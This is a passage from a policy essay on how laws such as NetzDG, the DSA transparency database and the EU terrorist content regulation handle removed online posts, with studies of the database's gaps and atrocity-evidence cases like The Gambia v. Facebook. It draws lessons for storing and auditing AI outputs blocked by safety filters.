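If somebody threatens a woman on social media, she may want the platform to remove the post and the police to prosecute the sender, but removing the post could destroy the evidence. Germany's Bundestag addressed this in the *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (NetzDG, 2017). When a large social network removed illegal content after a complaint, it had to store that content in the EU for ten weeks as evidence. It also had to document every complaint and what it did in response.

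The provision doesn't specify who may open the stored posts or how securely the network must keep them. Germany repealed most of the law in May 2024 to make way for the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has no equivalent general duty to store removed posts.

### The Digital Services Act's public database

Under the DSA, a platform that removes or restricts a post must send the user a *statement of reasons*. In it, the platform must say what it did, which law or rule it relied on, what facts led to the decision and whether software made the decision. The platform must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

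The database records decisions but not the posts themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database also omits the user's options for challenging a decision, since those matter only to the user. Each statement is searchable for 180 days and available for bulk download for 540 days. The Commission then moves the files to its own archive, while a public dashboard shows totals for the last five years. Each downloadable file comes with a hash, so researchers can check that their copy is complete.

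| Rule | What is kept | How long | Purpose | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Removed content and related account data | 6 months, or longer during a legal challenge | Complaints, legal challenges and terrorism cases | Use limited to these purposes; high security |
| US child abuse reporting law | Contents of the report to the CyberTipline | 1 year, or longer by choice | Investigating and preventing child sexual exploitation | Federal cybersecurity framework |
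| Germany's NetzDG, until 2024 | Illegal content removed after a complaint | 10 weeks | Evidence | Storage inside the EU |
| DSA database | The decision and the reasons for it | 180 days in search, 540 days for download, then an archive | Public scrutiny | Platforms must remove personal data |

If the platform removed Rana's video as terrorist content under the EU regulation, it could delete its copy after six months. If it removed the video under its own rules, it might not have to keep a copy. However, the DSA gives her at least six months to complain, and the platform would need the video to decide her complaint. In either case, a researcher could still download a statement recording the removal a year later, but nobody could identify the killers from that statement.

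### What researchers found in the database

Before the DSA, platforms mostly published totals covering six months or more. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the DSA database revolutionary because outsiders can look at individual decisions. Several teams have since tested how much they can learn from these decisions.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted to the database in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found striking inconsistencies, most of all at X. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, but their statements in the database included no fully automated decisions. At least one of the two accounts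 is wrong, or they use different definitions, and an outsider can't tell which.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from the same eight platforms, covering the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. They found that most of the early problems remained. In the first 100 days, an average of about 43% of each platform's statements gave "scope of platform service" as the reason, a category broad enough to include nudity, age limits and banned goods. A year later the average was 41%. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

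On May 10, 2024, TikTok submitted about 12,000 impossible statements, in which it reported moderating content before anyone had published it. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but such errors can matter a lot in a study that filters for rare cases. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions, which mostly concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, and that every decision was made on the day the content appeared. Tessa and colleagues consider this implausible because deepfakes are hard to detect by hand at that scale.

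Tessa and colleagues also tried to explain sudden jumps in moderation. They picked the eight most prominent peaks and compared the statements from each with those from the surrounding weeks. They could confidently connect only one peak to the elections. On September 11, 2024, LinkedIn removed a large number of comments that it had labelled as harmful to civic discourse or elections, and most were about 45 days old. For several of the other peaks, the statements were too vague to show the cause. The statements from Facebook's largest peak, for instance, looked just like those from its ordinary days, with the same general reference to a section of Meta's terms.

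An AI company that kept only scores and categories would have the same trouble explaining a rise in its block rate.

### What a decision record leaves out

Better reporting would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos as terrorist propaganda. The 1,000 statements could be identical whether 900 of the videos are propaganda and 100 are recordings by witnesses like Rana, or the reverse, since each statement records only that the platform classed a video as propaganda. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, and argues for publishing precision and recall (also called sensitivity). Calculating either requires someone to review a sample of the content.

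*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examines what a reader can do with only the record of a decision and the items it cites. It lists ten questions that such a record should answer. The database's format allows full answers to four, including who decided and under which rule, and partial answers to two. It has no place to record why the matter was uncertain, what the decision depends on, whether someone else could work through the decision again, or how to challenge it.

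A language model then graded 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and Brandes checked the grades. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", the French word for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is tiny, and most of it comes from one day, but it shows how a platform can fill in every required field without giving a reader any useful information.

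Brandes also changed one of his test records to describe a disagreement between reviewers as unanimous agreement. The false record passed all his automatic checks. A reader would have needed another record, not written by the decision-maker, to catch it. This is another reason for an AI filter to keep its own log, separate from anything the company's staff write about a block.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how useful the database is. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, analysed 3.52 billion statements over 20 months and concluded that the database falls short of its objectives, partly because of how the Commission designed it. *Trading nuance for scale*, which used 439 million statements, finds that the database is a useful new tool for researchers and civil society despite its shortcomings. Both conclusions can be right, because outsiders can use the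 database to catch a platform contradicting itself, as X did, but not to check whether a particular removal was justified.

Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that separate DSA rules letting qualified researchers request data from very large platforms took effect on October 29, 2025. A researcher could try to use these rules to see a sample of removed videos, if the platform still has the videos. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that a platform can object to a request, and that the researcher and the regulator have little opportunity to verify the objection.

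### Removed posts as evidence of atrocities

Videos like Rana's have led to criminal charges. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on videos of executions posted on social media.

In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the posts and videos it had cited as evidence in its reports and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11%, were no longer online. Some uploaders may have deleted their own posts, so this isn't the rate at which platforms destroy evidence. The figure also covers only material that Human Rights Watch had already found. If a filter stops a video within seconds of its upload, investigators may never learn that it existed.

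Human Rights Watch called for an independent archive to preserve such material and give investigators access to it. *Digital Lockers* (2021), from the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, compared possible designs. A law could compel platforms to hand over what they remove, as they already do with child abuse images. Platforms could instead cooperate voluntarily, or an independent group could collect the material itself. Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that runs the Syrian Archive, already does this by copying videos while they are still online.

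A compulsory archive would collect the most evidence, but it would also hold an enormous amount of violent and private material, including pictures of victims kept without their families' consent. Someone would have to decide which governments could use it, since a government might want access to find out who filmed its crimes.

### The Gambia and Facebook

In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts and pages connected to Myanmar's military, after United Nations investigators criticised the platform's role in the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook said it was preserving the data, including the content. The following year, The Gambia brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. In 2020 The Gambia asked a US court to order Facebook to hand over material from the removed accounts, along with records of the company's investigation.

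Facebook argued that the Stored Communications Act prevented it from disclosing users' communications. The Act protects messages that a provider stores as a backup. In September 2021 Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled for The Gambia, reasoning that Facebook had permanently removed the content from its platform, so the copy it kept was no longer a backup.

In December 2021 District Judge James Boasberg narrowed that order. He held that the Act still protected the private communications even though Facebook had removed them. It is therefore risky to cite the original order for a general rule that removed content loses its legal protection.

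Facebook had preserved the material, so the dispute was entirely about access. It had meanwhile given some data from the accounts to a UN body investigating crimes in Myanmar, so its own choices partly determined which investigators saw the evidence. A law requiring AI companies to keep suppressed outputs would have the same problem unless it also specified who could obtain them.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, created the independent Oversight Board to review its content decisions. In a June 2023 ruling on a video of Armenian prisoners of war, the Board recommended that Meta develop a protocol for preserving information that could help prosecute atrocities, and for sharing it with the proper authorities where appropriate. The Board returned to the subject that December in decisions about videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. Meta has since told the Board that it has a consistent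 approach to retaining potential evidence of such crimes. It is unclear from public accounts how long Meta keeps the material or how an investigator can apply for it.

### How a blocked output differs from a removed post

The main argument for atrocity archives doesn't apply to most suppressed outputs. Rana's video is evidence of a killing because a camera recorded it. If a chatbot describes the same killing and a filter blocks the description, the description is evidence about the chatbot. The exception is material the user supplied. If Rana uploads the video to an AI service and asks for a translation of what the men are shouting, the blocked answer might help an investigator, but the upload would help much more.

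Investigators can't film the execution again, but a company can often rerun a prompt to see how its model behaves, so losing one draft matters less than losing the video. The draft is still needed when somebody has to prove what the model wrote on a particular day, as the family in the warfarin case does.

Other differences strengthen the case for keeping blocked outputs. Rana knows the platform removed her video. Her brother may still have the original on his phone, and Mnemonic may have copied it while it was online. A person whose question triggers an AI filter usually doesn't see the draft, so they can't save it or judge whether the filter was right.

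An AI company also has more to lose from a harmful draft than a platform has from a user's post. A platform can present the removal of a terrorist's video as good work, but an AI company that stores 1,800 harmful drafts is keeping a record of what its own product wrote. Platforms submit vague and contradictory statements even about other people's posts, so there is little reason to expect AI companies to report more candidly on their own models if nobody checks.

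Users' free-speech rights matter less when a filter blocks an AI's answer than when a platform removes a post. Rana has a free-speech interest in her post because she chose to publish it. A user whose request for a recipe is blocked loses a service they may have paid for, but none of their own speech. The loss can still be serious if the filter wrongly blocks questions about medicine or security.

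The platform laws mostly don't apply to suppressed outputs. The EU's regulation on terrorist content, for example, covers only services that store what users provide and make it public at the user's request. A chatbot could draft instructions for making explosives for an attack, which the regulation defines as terrorist content. But a blocked draft isn't user material stored for publication, so Article 6 would not require the company to keep it.

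### What AI companies could borrow

A fixed period would be useful even if legislators had to guess at its length. In the warfarin case, the pharmacy deleted its March 1 draft about two weeks before the family complained. A rule like Germany's would have required it to keep the draft for ten weeks, until May 10, so an investigator could have read it. A six-month rule would have extended that to September. Neither period would be long enough for a case like The Gambia's, which began years after the violence, but most complaints about bad advice from a chatbot should arrive sooner. Unless a law required the period, European companies would still have to justify it under the GDPR's limit on storage.

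An AI company could also define its purposes as narrowly as Article 6 does, for instance by using stored drafts only to investigate complaints and check the filter.

The American rules for firms that store material for NCMEC are the best model for separate storage. They limit access to a few people and require encryption and a yearly outside audit. Article 6 doesn't mention access logs, but a company could hardly prove that its staff had opened drafts only for the permitted purposes without recording who opened each one and why.

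Appeals need more adaptation. When Rana complains, the platform can watch the video again and put it back. A user who believes a filter wrongly blocked an answer could ask for a similar review, and a reviewer with the stored draft could release it if it was harmless. But an attacker could also appeal and use the results to learn what the filter blocks. The company could limit appeals per account and give only a short reason when it upholds a block. It wouldn't have to show the user the draft, because only the reviewer needs to read it.

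AI companies could also publish a statement for every block. The volume would be manageable. TikTok alone submitted 646 million statements in the eight months that Tessa and colleagues studied, or about 2.6 million a day. A chatbot that answered a billion queries a day and blocked 0.05% of them would produce 500,000 statements a day. But statements with only a category and the word "automated" would be as uninformative as many of the platforms' own. Readers would learn more if an outside auditor checked samples of the stored drafts and delivered answers, then published the filter's error rates.
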